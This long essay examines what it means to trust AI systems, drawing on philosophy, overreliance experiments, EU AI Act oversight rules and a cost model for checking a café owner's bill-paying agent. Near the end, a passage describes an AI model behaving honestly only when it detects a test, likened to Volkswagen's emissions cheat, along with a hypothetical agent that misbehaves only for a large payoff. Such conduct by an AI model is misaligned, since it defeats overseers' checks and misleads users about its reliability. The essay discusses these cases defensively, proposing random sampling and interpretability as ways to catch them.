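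The result counts against the idea that people use "trust" as just a loose word for reliance. If they did, "I trust the moon" should sound fine, because few things are more reliable than the moon, and sailors plan around the tides it causes.

But the moon sentence may sound odd only because it is hard to think of anything the moon is supposed to do for us. "I trust the AI" brings a task to mind, and so does "I trust the brakes", which sounds natural although nobody thinks that brakes mean well. Comparing AI with brakes would show more about whether people credit AI with intentions than comparing it with the moon. It would also help to ask people who find "I trust the AI" natural whether an AI could betray them.

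The way people use a word can be good evidence of what it means. If competent speakers know that AI systems have no goodwill and still say they trust them, then "trust" in ordinary English doesn't require goodwill. If they say it because they think the systems care about them, the word may require goodwill, and they are mistaken about the systems. Either way, their usage doesn't show that an AI agent has goodwill or can make a commitment.

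The evidence about what people mean when they talk of trusting AI is mixed. Viehoff cites a finding by Malle and Ullman that people who think AI agents can be more or less trustworthy are no more likely than others to hold them fully morally responsible, which suggests that many speakers aren't confused. But he also cites work by Kneer and Stuart in which young adults were more likely than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to seemingly autonomous technology.

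### What hangs on the word

Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy can deceive people about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. The philosopher Pepijn Al worries that it makes developers seem to share responsibility with their systems, or to have none. Joanna Bryson expects some companies to exploit this by blaming a system's autonomy when their product does harm. In medicine, DeCamp and Tilburt fear that patients who hear about "trust" in accurate machines will come to value their doctors less.

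Talk of trust may also be a way to sell things. Tallant calls efforts to promote trust in automated cars a marketing move. Caltagirone and colleagues quote Laux and others, who say that official talk of trustworthy AI has the strategic purpose of getting people to use AI more.

Viehoff grants that people may define a word one way and use it another. In an example from Sally Haslanger, the staff of a school would say that a parent is someone's biological mother or father, but in practice they use the word for whoever looks after the child. If people apply "trust" to AI while assuming that whatever they trust must mean well, they will make mistakes. They could avoid these mistakes by no longer saying they trust AI, or by continuing to say it but dropping the assumption.

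Viehoff keeps the word "trust" mainly because people also need to be able to distrust AI. If a system is not the kind of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this would deprive them of a useful kind of suspicion and anger, especially towards technology that large companies more or less force on them. He adds that public distrust might push designers to do better, somewhat as therapeutic trust is meant to improve a teenager's behaviour.

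Often people could direct this distrust at the company. Someone who suspects that a shopping assistant favours its maker's products has good reason to distrust the maker. Viehoff's argument is stronger when nobody intended the harm. Chen mentions that judges and parole officers have used algorithms to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and that these algorithms turned out to be biased against some marginalised groups. A defendant from one of those groups has more to worry about than occasional errors, because the errors tend to go against people like him. "Unreliable" seems too weak a word for such an algorithm, even if no programmer intended the bias.

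Viehoff accepts that this is partly an empirical question, and that the effects of changing how people talk are hard to predict. Researchers could describe the same failure to two groups, calling the system "trustworthy" for one and "reliable" for the other, and ask who should pay for the damage. If both groups gave the same answers, much of Ryan's worry would disappear.

Meanwhile, speakers can at least make clear who is responsible. Suppose the tax office fines the café owner because her return never arrived. The company might write that it is sorry her assistant let her down. If it instead writes that its software failed to file her return and wrongly reported that it had, it is much clearer whom she should ask to pay the fine.

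## How trust in AI forms without a decision

The café owner probably read her agent's first few reports closely. Three months later she may only glance at the total, and she would be unable to name a moment when she decided to trust the agent. To study how this kind of trust forms, psychologists give people advice from an AI system and record what they say about the system, how sure they feel and what they do. These three measures often don't match.

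### From cues to reliance

Everett and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers call trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the system, for instance that it is accurate or honest. Trust itself is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system when things could go wrong. Trusting behaviour is what people then do, such as taking its advice. In the model most psychologists use, the judgement leads to trust, and trust leads to the behaviour.

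The judgement often rests on very little evidence. People form impressions of a stranger's competence and character within moments, and irrelevant features such as good looks mislead them. Everett and colleagues say that people who treat AI systems as social beings judge them in the same way. A chatbot answers at once in friendly, well-formed sentences. Such an answer from a person would be some evidence of knowledge, since someone who knows little about pensions, for example, usually hesitates when asked about them. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake fluency for accuracy or expertise.

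Confident wording has a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often models worded their answers too confidently and how often people relied on answers that contained confident phrases. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough measure of risk. If a model is overconfident in 16% of its answers and people rely on confident answers half the time, the risk is 8%. The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times that in English.

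People also form impressions of a system's motives. Some researchers therefore distinguish trust that a system will do its job ("performance trust") from trust that it is sincere and ethical ("moral trust"). A user can have moral trust in a chatbot without any theory about whether software has motives, if she reacts to it as she would to a person who seems to mean well.

Because users infer all this for themselves, developers can make a system reliable but cannot make people trust it. Seeing how a system works might help users judge it better, but studies disagree about whether it increases their trust.

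Past success is another cue, and trust in a new colleague grows with it. With an AI adviser, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly relied on it heavily from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, except that his climbers needed weeks of practice to acquire it.

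### Following wrong answers

AI advice is often right, so following it is often sensible. People overrely on it when they follow wrong advice and could have done better without it. To measure overreliance, researchers have to make the advice wrong on purpose. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for example, describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers and measured how far they influenced people's finished work.

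In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked 123 students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an "adviser", the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and learned whether they were right. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer.

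Students whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time, and those whose adviser had been right half the time switched 80% of the time. Even students who had just seen their adviser get four questions in a row wrong switched 61% of the time. Some would have changed their answers anyway, because they had been unsure about the fifth question, but the researchers estimated that this would happen only about 40% of the time.

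These students knew that the adviser was bad. They rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right, and said it was often wrong. But they had trouble telling why. Someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them, yet they thought it about as likely that it was making mistakes.

In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. People followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time. This difference may reflect the quality of the arguments as much as trust, because the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

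Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Three more capable models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people treat wrong answers from AI, not how often AI gives them.

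In the third experiment, some of the 843 participants could ask the AI for advice and the others could not. Some in each group also gained or lost money depending on whether their answers were right.

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

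When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and they got fewer answers right. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, people answered "I don't know" only 1% of the time, compared with 35% when there was no AI. An AI's answer can therefore affect people who haven't chosen to consult it.

Choosing an answer is still an action, and the participants were free to ignore the AI, but their confidence seems to have been less under their control. In the second experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at about 30 on average, and people with AI at about 76. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer and charging them ten for each wrong one made them ask the AI slightly less often and raised their share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, but their confidence fell only to about 74.

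This roughly fits the idea that people can decide whether to consult a source but not how convincing they find it. The test is imperfect because the money rewarded accuracy rather than trust or doubt.

Other experiments have found that people become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes three by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of a test that measures whether people stop to reflect. They could consult an AI assistant, whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice improved their scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no AI. Yet consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". According to Marcoccia and colleagues, neither payment nor time pressure eliminated it.

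People may examine an AI's right answers more closely than its wrong ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants were right 67% of the time when the model was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. But they were less confident, took longer and asked more follow-up questions when it was right. The researchers suggest this was because the correct answers were surprising and the wrong ones matched people's intuitions. If so, the participants were checking the answers against intuitions that were a poor guide on these questions.

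### Flattery

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on "need for cognition", which roughly means they enjoy thinking hard, resisted best. These are only associations, and advisers may have flattered people more if they were already starting to agree.

Everett and colleagues mention a preprint suggesting that people see "sycophantic" AI systems, which tend to agree with their users, as more intelligent and more moral. Agreement can be a sign of competence, because if you are right about something, anyone who agrees with you is right about it too. But it isn't one when the system would have agreed whatever you said.

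*Folie à 1* argues that people who think they trust a language model are really trusting only their own judgement, and that the model's human-like manner hides this from them. The title plays on *folie à deux*, a delusion that one person passes to another, and the paper discusses reports of psychotic delusions induced by language models. The argument fits a man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him well, but it doesn't fit the students, who gave up their own answers because the adviser disagreed with them.

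### Distrusting the adviser but taking the advice

People can also say they distrust an AI system and follow its advice anyway. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. Yet they tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice and, according to Everett and colleagues, about as far as they did for human advice. Wolff also found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers across four studies.

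If trusting an adviser just means holding a belief about them that one would state if asked, then these people trusted the human advisers more, and it is puzzling that this made so little difference to what they did.

In the first study of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. Everyone read advice written by GPT-4o, but half thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. The supposed philosopher got higher ratings for reliability, but his advice was no more persuasive.

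This result alone is not very puzzling, because a small difference in trust should make only a small difference to behaviour. The average trust ratings were 58 out of 100 for the philosopher and 51 for the AI. Selfish and unselfish advice led to answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. If people had followed the AI less in proportion to its lower rating, that gap would have shrunk by only about 1.5 points, which the study was too small to detect.

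The second study, with 490 people, is harder to explain away. Participants first asked "AdviceAI" two questions of their own. Half received sensible answers and half received nonsense, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates by holding daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first group rated the advice at 38 and the second at −33. Both groups later read the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma they had already answered. The second group showed no sign of resisting it more than the first.

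The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the advice convinced people on its merits, just as you could believe your accused friend because of the holiday records without taking her word for anything. Some read a recommendation to sell the laptop for the higher price, with good reasons. Others read the recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma. The two versions were about equally persuasive. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold cheaply, and moved about 7 points in the opposite direction.

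Landes and colleagues conclude that people take the AI's recommendation when it "seems good enough". This recalls Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones. If a sum of whole numbers comes out as a fraction, the mistake is clear without redoing the addition, whereas a great mistake may not be. The participants noticed clear mistakes but didn't check the reasoning behind the recommendations.

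None of this refutes philosophers who think that trust involves belief, because people's general ratings of a system may not cover everything they believe about it. Keren could say that someone who thought AdviceAI was bad in general still believed it was trustworthy about the laptop. The people who had seen the nonsense raised their average rating from −33 to about 1 after reading the sensible advice, which gives this some support. But they may have raised it because the advice had already persuaded them. Keren's account requires the belief to come first, as their reason for not checking.

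Nguyen's account fits these results better. On his view, people can accept a recommendation because it doesn't occur to them to question it, and absurd reasons for it make them start. A questionnaire about trustworthiness also makes them question what they would otherwise accept, which could be why their answers are a poor guide to how they behave when they haven't been asked about trust.

### Belief offloading

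These experiments lasted minutes, and people may come to trust a system differently when they use it for months. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* said the same of a similar study. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes what might happen over a longer time. People already "offload" memory when they save phone numbers instead of learning them. In belief offloading, they rely on something outside themselves to form, keep or revise a belief.

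Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her word a message to her boyfriend about something he does. If she uses only the wording, she has offloaded a writing task. But the reply might also say that he has been inconsiderate. If she adopts that view, whether this counts as belief offloading depends on Guingrich and colleagues' three conditions.

1. Uptake: she comes to believe that he doesn't respect her, partly because of what the chatbot wrote.
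2. Formation: she reasons from this belief or acts on it, for instance by starting an argument.
3. Integration: she goes on believing it, and it guides what she thinks and does later.

The belief may then lead her to see his late replies and choice of restaurants as further signs of disrespect.

Someone who asks an AI system for information can still make up her own mind. She does so if she asks which of two shops is cheaper and then chooses one, or asks for the arguments for and against a policy and then weighs them. Guingrich and colleagues call this delegation. It becomes offloading if she supports the policy mainly because the system did, or keeps supporting it because the system keeps agreeing.

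Their definition of belief offloading formally requires all three conditions, but they later write that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief becomes settled. If all three are required, an experiment that ends after five conversations could not show belief offloading. The second condition is also weak evidence of belief, because people can act on something they accept without believing it. For example, a newcomer may go to the supermarket a chatbot recommended without having an opinion about whether it is the best one.

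It is also unclear what is special about AI here, since a friend could call the boyfriend inconsiderate with the same results. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI system generates or frames a claim rather than passing on a belief that someone already holds, but a friend may also put things in a way that would never have occurred to you. Their point about scale is more convincing. Millions of people consult the same few models, so a change to one model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

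People can offload a belief intentionally, by asking for a verdict they mean to adopt. They choose where to look but not what they will find, like the reader who opens her book to find the first word on page 3, so this is not quite believing at will. In unintentional cases, they don't even choose to look. The woman who asked for help with wording came away with an opinion of her boyfriend, which may seem to her entirely her own. If she hasn't noticed the chatbot's influence, she has no reason to correct for it.

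### Which remedies change behaviour

If people can't decide to be less impressed, they have to control their reaction indirectly, by changing what they see, when they see it or what they learn afterwards. Some of these methods mostly change what people say or how they feel.

Warnings seem to be weak. Every student in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, yet they still took its side on the final question 79% of the time. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it may have helped a little, but most of the effect remained. Showing people that a system is bad can also fail to reduce its influence. The nonsense from AdviceAI greatly lowered its ratings but didn't make its later advice any less persuasive.

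Systems could express uncertainty. If confident wording encourages people to rely on an answer, hedged wording should make them more careful. The closest evidence comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, in which participants who saw inconsistent explanations from the model felt less confident but were no more accurate. An honest "I'm not sure" differs from inconsistency and might work better, but only if the system said it about the questions it was likely to get wrong. If it hedged every answer, users would soon ignore the hedging.

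People could also decide before they see the AI's answer. This gives them something to compare it with, but they may still give way to it. The students had answered every question before they met the adviser. In Wolff's fourth study, people also decided first and often changed their minds when the advice opposed them. Neither result shows what would have happened if they had seen the advice first. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos whose title says that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance. Deciding first probably helps most when people have good grounds for their answers, because someone who has guessed has little reason to keep the guess. Students who felt surer of their answers changed them less often.

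Having money at stake made people in the film experiments ask the AI less often and get more answers right. But they still did worse than people who had no AI.

Feedback on errors worked best for teaching people to tell helpful models from unhelpful ones. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. People who got no feedback followed the helpful models 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, so they had not learned to tell them apart. Feedback also changed people's estimates of how often the adviser had been wrong, which roughly matched the truth in the first experiment.

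Unfortunately, people often ask AI about things they won't get quick feedback on. The café owner may not hear from the tax office for months. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was the reason. Nobody will ever tell the owner of the laptop whether he should have kept his promise to his uncle.

### Awareness and Article 14

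The European Union's AI Act addresses this tendency. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include many of those used to select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, but not a chatbot that gives advice about laptops.

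The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Just knowing that people overrely on AI is unlikely to correct a tendency they didn't choose. Most of the students sided with the adviser even though they knew something much more specific, that it had just been wrong four times.

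A recruiter who knows about automation bias is in a similar position to Frost-Arnold's Greenleaf, who can't tell how prejudiced he is. She may know that she relies too much on the system's ranking of applicants, but not which applicants it has ranked wrongly. If she trusted every ranking a little less, she would reject some good advice along with the bad.

The recruiter can't choose how impressive the ranking will look, but awareness can still give her a reason to use indirect control, just as a man who knows that he overspends can leave his bank card at home. She could read and score some of the applications before opening the ranking. Her firm could also interview a few applicants whom the system ranked low, to find out whether it was right about them. That would give her the kind of feedback that helped the students.

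Article 14 of the EU AI Act includes a check that doesn't depend on anyone feeling suspicious. When certain systems identify someone from a distance, for instance by their face, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The check may still fail if both people see the system's answer first, because each may then defer to it, and their agreement would add very little evidence that the match is correct.

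For most high-risk systems, though, the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and a firm could try to satisfy this with a training video and an on-screen notice. The planted falsehoods in the overreliance experiments suggest a better test. A firm could insert known errors into the system's output, count how many its overseers catch, and tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

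## When relying on AI without checking is justified

The café owner's agent now pays her suppliers too, about 20 bills a week. She spends a few minutes comparing each payment with the bill before she approves it. If she always has to do this, the agent will save her very little work, so she wants to know when she can reasonably stop.

Someone who lets an AI agent pay suppliers without checking its work should base her confidence on the agent's actual performance, and she needs more confidence when more money is at stake. Feeling confident isn't enough, because fluent and friendly messages can make people confident in an agent that pays the wrong suppliers.

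### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust an AI system to keep some "contract", meaning anything the system is supposed to do, whether or not anybody has written it down. The café owner's contract might be that the agent pays each supplier the right amount, once. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, so it can be trustworthy for one contract but not another. For example, an agent that pays every bill correctly may still leave customers' addresses where anyone can read them.

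The idea comes partly from Hawley's view that people trust those who have made a commitment. But it doesn't require software to make a commitment, because Jacovi and colleagues take the word "contract" to imply an obligation on the developer.

They call trust "warranted" if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract. Suppose a developer has built an accurate agent with a professional-looking app. One customer trusts the agent because of how the app looks, and another because she has watched it pay bills correctly. Both are right to think the agent is accurate. But if the developer replaced it with a worse one and kept the same app, only the second customer would begin to doubt it. Her trust is therefore warranted and the first customer's is not, even though he has lost nothing so far.

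This suggests a way to measure warranted trust. Researchers can record how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues that comes close to this. Halfway through a series of tasks, people learned how often a model had been right. Those who learned that it had been right 55% of the time later agreed with it about 75% of the time, while those whose model had always been right agreed with it 85–90% of the time. People did rely more on the more accurate model, but not much more.

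Trust can have the right cause and still be excessive. An owner who stops checking after three correct payments is responding to the agent's performance, but an agent that gets one bill in ten wrong will usually pay three in a row correctly. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, therefore want trust to be warranted and also justified, meaning the person should have good grounds for thinking the system is reliable.

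### Relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi defend "trust as anti-monitoring", the view that to trust a system is to rely on it while monitoring it little or not at all. One advantage of this view is that researchers can observe monitoring. They may learn more by counting how often a doctor re-examines scans that a system has already classified than by asking him how much he trusts the system.

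It also matters why a doctor isn't monitoring an AI system. He may have read that it did well in tests, yet leave its results unchecked only because his hospital gives him no choice. If he would check them given the chance, he doesn't trust the system in the way Ferrario and Loi recommend. They think a person's reason for monitoring less should be a justified belief that the system is reliable, and they illustrate this with four physicians.

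| | Rarely checks the system | Checks it closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Has good grounds for thinking it reliable** | A trained physician who has used it many times and knows what errors it makes | A careful physician who finds it useful but wants to catch obvious errors |
| **Has no such grounds** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago |

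The trained physician and the enthusiast behave the same way, so a researcher who only counted how often each checked the AI's output could not tell which was being reckless.

The careful physician seems to be doing nothing wrong either. She may know as much about the system as her trained colleague but check it more because her patients are more seriously ill. How much to monitor a system depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error would do, as well as on the grounds for thinking the system reliable.

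A friend or employee may also resent being checked on. As far as anyone knows, the café owner's AI agent won't, so she can decide whether to check its work mainly by comparing the effort of checking with the loss it prevents.

### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the share of bills that the agent pays correctly, *L* the loss from a wrong payment, *d* the share of wrong payments that a check catches in time, and *c* the cost of a check. A check is worth making when

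(1 − *p*) · *d* · *L* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a wrong payment costs the owner £500, her checks catch 80% of wrong payments, and each check takes £5 worth of her time. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 1.25% of payments are wrong (5 ÷ (0.8 × 500)), which means the agent is less than 98.75% accurate. If it is 97% accurate, each check saves her £12 on average, which is more than the £5 of time it takes. If it is 99.5% accurate, each check saves her only £2 on average, so checking is not worthwhile.

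She is entitled to consider her own convenience. If she became so busy that a check cost her £20, she could reasonably stop checking once the agent was 95% accurate. But being busy would give her no more reason than before to think that any particular bill was right. As with handing over keys for money, a practical reason can justify the action without supporting the belief.

She also has to find out how accurate the agent is. If she checks about 240 payments and finds them all correct, she can be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that the agent is at least 98.75% accurate, because an agent with exactly that accuracy would have just under a 5% chance of making 240 correct payments in a row. At 20 bills a week, this takes her 12 weeks. If one of the payments turns out to be wrong, she will need to check about 380 instead.

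These numbers hold only if she notices every mistake. If her checks catch only 80% of mistakes and 1.25% of the bills are wrong, she would find an error in 1% of the bills, so she would need about 300 clean checks.

An average can also hide large differences between cases. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions with two possible answers correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing. If an explanation shows that the model does much better on some types of case than on others, people can still rely on it for those types of case. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing when it is likely to be right.

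Suppose that 16 of the café owner's 20 weekly bills come from regular suppliers, and the agent pays 99.9% of those correctly. The other four come from new suppliers, and it gets only 95% of them right. Checking a new supplier's bill saves her £20 on average, whereas checking a regular one saves her 40p, so she should check only the new suppliers' bills. If she went by the agent's overall accuracy, about 98.9%, she would wrongly conclude that no bills were worth checking.

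The formula treats *d* as fixed, but people may check less carefully as a system improves. Buijsman describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the candidates and clicked on less of the information.

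The same thing could happen in the café. When the agent is 97% accurate and the owner catches 80% of its mistakes, the ones she misses cost her £3 per bill on average. If a new version is 98% accurate but she becomes careless and catches only half of its mistakes, the ones she misses cost her £5 per bill. She would be better off checking a few bills properly than glancing at all of them.

### Why some checks must continue

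Suppose the owner checks 300 payments in the spring, finds nothing wrong, and stops checking. After that, she learns about the agent's accuracy only when a supplier complains. If a software change makes the agent less accurate in the summer, she will go on relying on spring results that no longer apply.

She can avoid this by checking a few payments at random. If the agent is 99.5% accurate, each check costs her £5 and prevents an average of £2 in losses. She pays the other £3 to find out whether the agent has changed.

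How many payments she should check depends on how quickly she needs to know that the agent has become less accurate. Suppose its accuracy falls to 95%. Each check then has a 4% chance of catching a wrong payment, so on average she will need 25 checks to catch one. At two checks a week, that will take about 12 weeks, during which the agent will make about a dozen wrong payments, costing around £6,000. At five checks a week, she will catch one after about five weeks and five wrong payments. The three extra checks cost £15 a week, which is worth paying if she thinks such a drop is at all likely.

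On the anti-monitoring view, someone who samples in this way trusts her agent slightly less than someone who never checks. If so, complete trust is the wrong aim, at least with systems that can change. She can still have the convenience of trust, because between samples she can stop thinking about the bills, as Nguyen's climber stops thinking about a rope she inspected that morning.

### Does a good record need an explanation?

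So far, the owner has judged the agent only by its results. She doesn't know how it works, and even its developers cannot say in much detail why it does one thing rather than another. They can look up every calculation it makes, but Buijsman explains that there are too many to survey and that each is hard to interpret on its own. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in such an opaque system.

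Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that trust in AI can be justified without an explanation of how the system works. He accepts that some kinds of trust may require an explanation. For example, to trust that a friend will look after your cat out of goodwill, you need some idea of why she is doing it. But he thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way, because they have no minds and so no goodwill. Other kinds of trust do suit them, including Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and giving a system discretion over a task. For these, Baron thinks evidence that the system works well is enough.

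In an interview on ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron imagines finding an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time you find that they suit your taste extremely well. He thinks you can reasonably rely on the device even if nobody could explain it, even in principle. Doctors can do the same with a diagnostic system by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, in Australia as well as in America, without looking inside it. He grants that an explanation would make it easier to rely on such a system.

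The recipe device is an easy case, because you find out at dinner whether it was right, and a mistake spoils only one meal. If it began recommending wild mushrooms, most people would want to know more about how it worked, no matter how good its soups had been.

Ning Fan rejects Baron's conclusion and argues that these systems are too opaque to be appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

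There is a similar dispute about AI in science. Scientists constantly use results that they haven't checked. Koskinen (2023) points out that they are supposed to manage this dependence through trust between responsible people, under the control of institutions. She calls reliance on an opaque AI system "blind" and thinks it doesn't fit this picture, because nobody may ever be able to see what the result depends on. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that scientists face some uncertainty even without AI, because any conclusion they draw from past cases may be wrong.

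Medical practice also supports Baron's view. Buijsman reports Alex London's argument that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work. If hospitals insisted on explainable systems that were less accurate, some diseases would go undiagnosed. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that humans are opaque too, and argues that people could have several kinds of trust in an opaque military system if it had always worked as intended under many different test conditions.

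Explanations also have to be trustworthy, because a method for explaining a classifier can give a plausible but false account of it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) therefore proposes comparing several methods, which should give the same explanation in comparable cases. Suppose one method indicates that a classifier responded to a shadow on the lung, and another that it responded to the hospital's label in the corner of the scan. A doctor then has no good reason to believe either. If the methods agree, she has some reason to believe them, although they might share a flaw.

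*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge. In this model, an explanation can fail even if the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and has the same interests as the listener. Explainers who know more may even find it harder to explain. If this is right, better explanations will never entirely remove the need for trust.

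Ferrario and Loi add that explanations don't give users a reason to monitor less. A doctor who asks why a system flagged a scan and considers whether the answer makes sense is monitoring the system, so on their account the explanation doesn't increase her trust in it. But it may help her catch errors, which would give patients a reason to trust the doctor and the system together. Patients may therefore have more reason to rely on medical AI if their doctors don't trust it completely.

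Baron seems right that an explanation isn't always necessary. But a record supports predictions only about cases similar to those in it, and an explanation can help people judge whether a new case is similar. If the café owner's agent has never dealt with two suppliers of the same name, her 300 clean checks don't show whether it would confuse two called Smith. She could predict that it would if she learned that it identifies suppliers by name alone.

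### When a record stops applying

According to Jacovi and colleagues, past results justify trust only if the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the system and conditions don't change much in the meantime. The tests must also be ones that a system would fail if it couldn't do what people trust it to do. Each of these assumptions can be false for current AI systems.

Suppose the owner asks her agent to negotiate a new lease. Its record with bills is very little evidence of how well it will negotiate. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and made cars slow down on the motorway. He says people usually discover such mistakes only through extensive testing. The problem is worse for language models because people use them for far more than their developers trained them to do, as Paaßen, Alpsancar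 and colleagues (2025) observe in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*.

A longer task can also be a new kind of task, because small errors add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. It will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Someone who has seen it do well on short jobs shouldn't assume it can be left unchecked for a day.

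Developers also replace the models their agents use. A new model can make fewer mistakes on average and still be worse at something that matters to a particular customer. Suppose the new one never gets an amount wrong but sometimes pays a bill before the goods have arrived, which the old one never did. The owner's 300 clean checks were all of the old model, so she can't learn about this problem from them.

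Jacovi and colleagues mention "model cards", standard documents in which developers report how a model performs. A new card might describe what has changed in general, but it won't cover how the model handles the owner's own suppliers. So when the developer changes the model, she should go back to checking most payments for a while, even if the app looks the same.

Test results can mislead even when the tasks and the model stay the same, if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose one agent always pays bills honestly, and another does so only when it detects a check. Both will pass every check they can detect, so however many of these checks the owner runs, she will have no more reason to think that she has the honest agent.

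In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it might learn to behave well only when it detects one.

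The café owner can partly deal with this by checking a random sample of payments after the agent has made them, so that the agent cannot predict which ones she will check. Random checks work less well against rare and serious misconduct, because an agent that misbehaved only when it could take a very large sum might pass every check until then.

Fan's position is most persuasive here. If researchers could look inside a model and see that it treated tests differently from real work, they would learn something that no number of passed tests could show. Baron could rightly answer that people would trust the researchers' method only if it had a good record itself. But researchers could build that record by testing the method on models in which they had deliberately planted the fault, so the record would not depend on the good behaviour of the model they were worried about.

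### A chatbot, a classifier and an agent

The same rule gives very different results for different systems. The table below uses invented figures and assumes a check catches 80% of errors. The last column gives the number of error-free cases needed to support the break-even accuracy at 95% confidence, provided any error would have been noticed.

| What the system does | Loss per error | Cost of a check | Break-even accuracy | Cases needed |
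|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a shop's opening hours | £10 | 40p | 95% | about 60 |
| A medical classifier clears a scan | £50,000 | £20 | 99.95% | about 6,000 |
| An agent pays bills of up to £500 | £500 | £5 | 98.75% | about 240 |
| An agent can empty a £20,000 account | £20,000 | £5 | 99.97% | about 9,600 |

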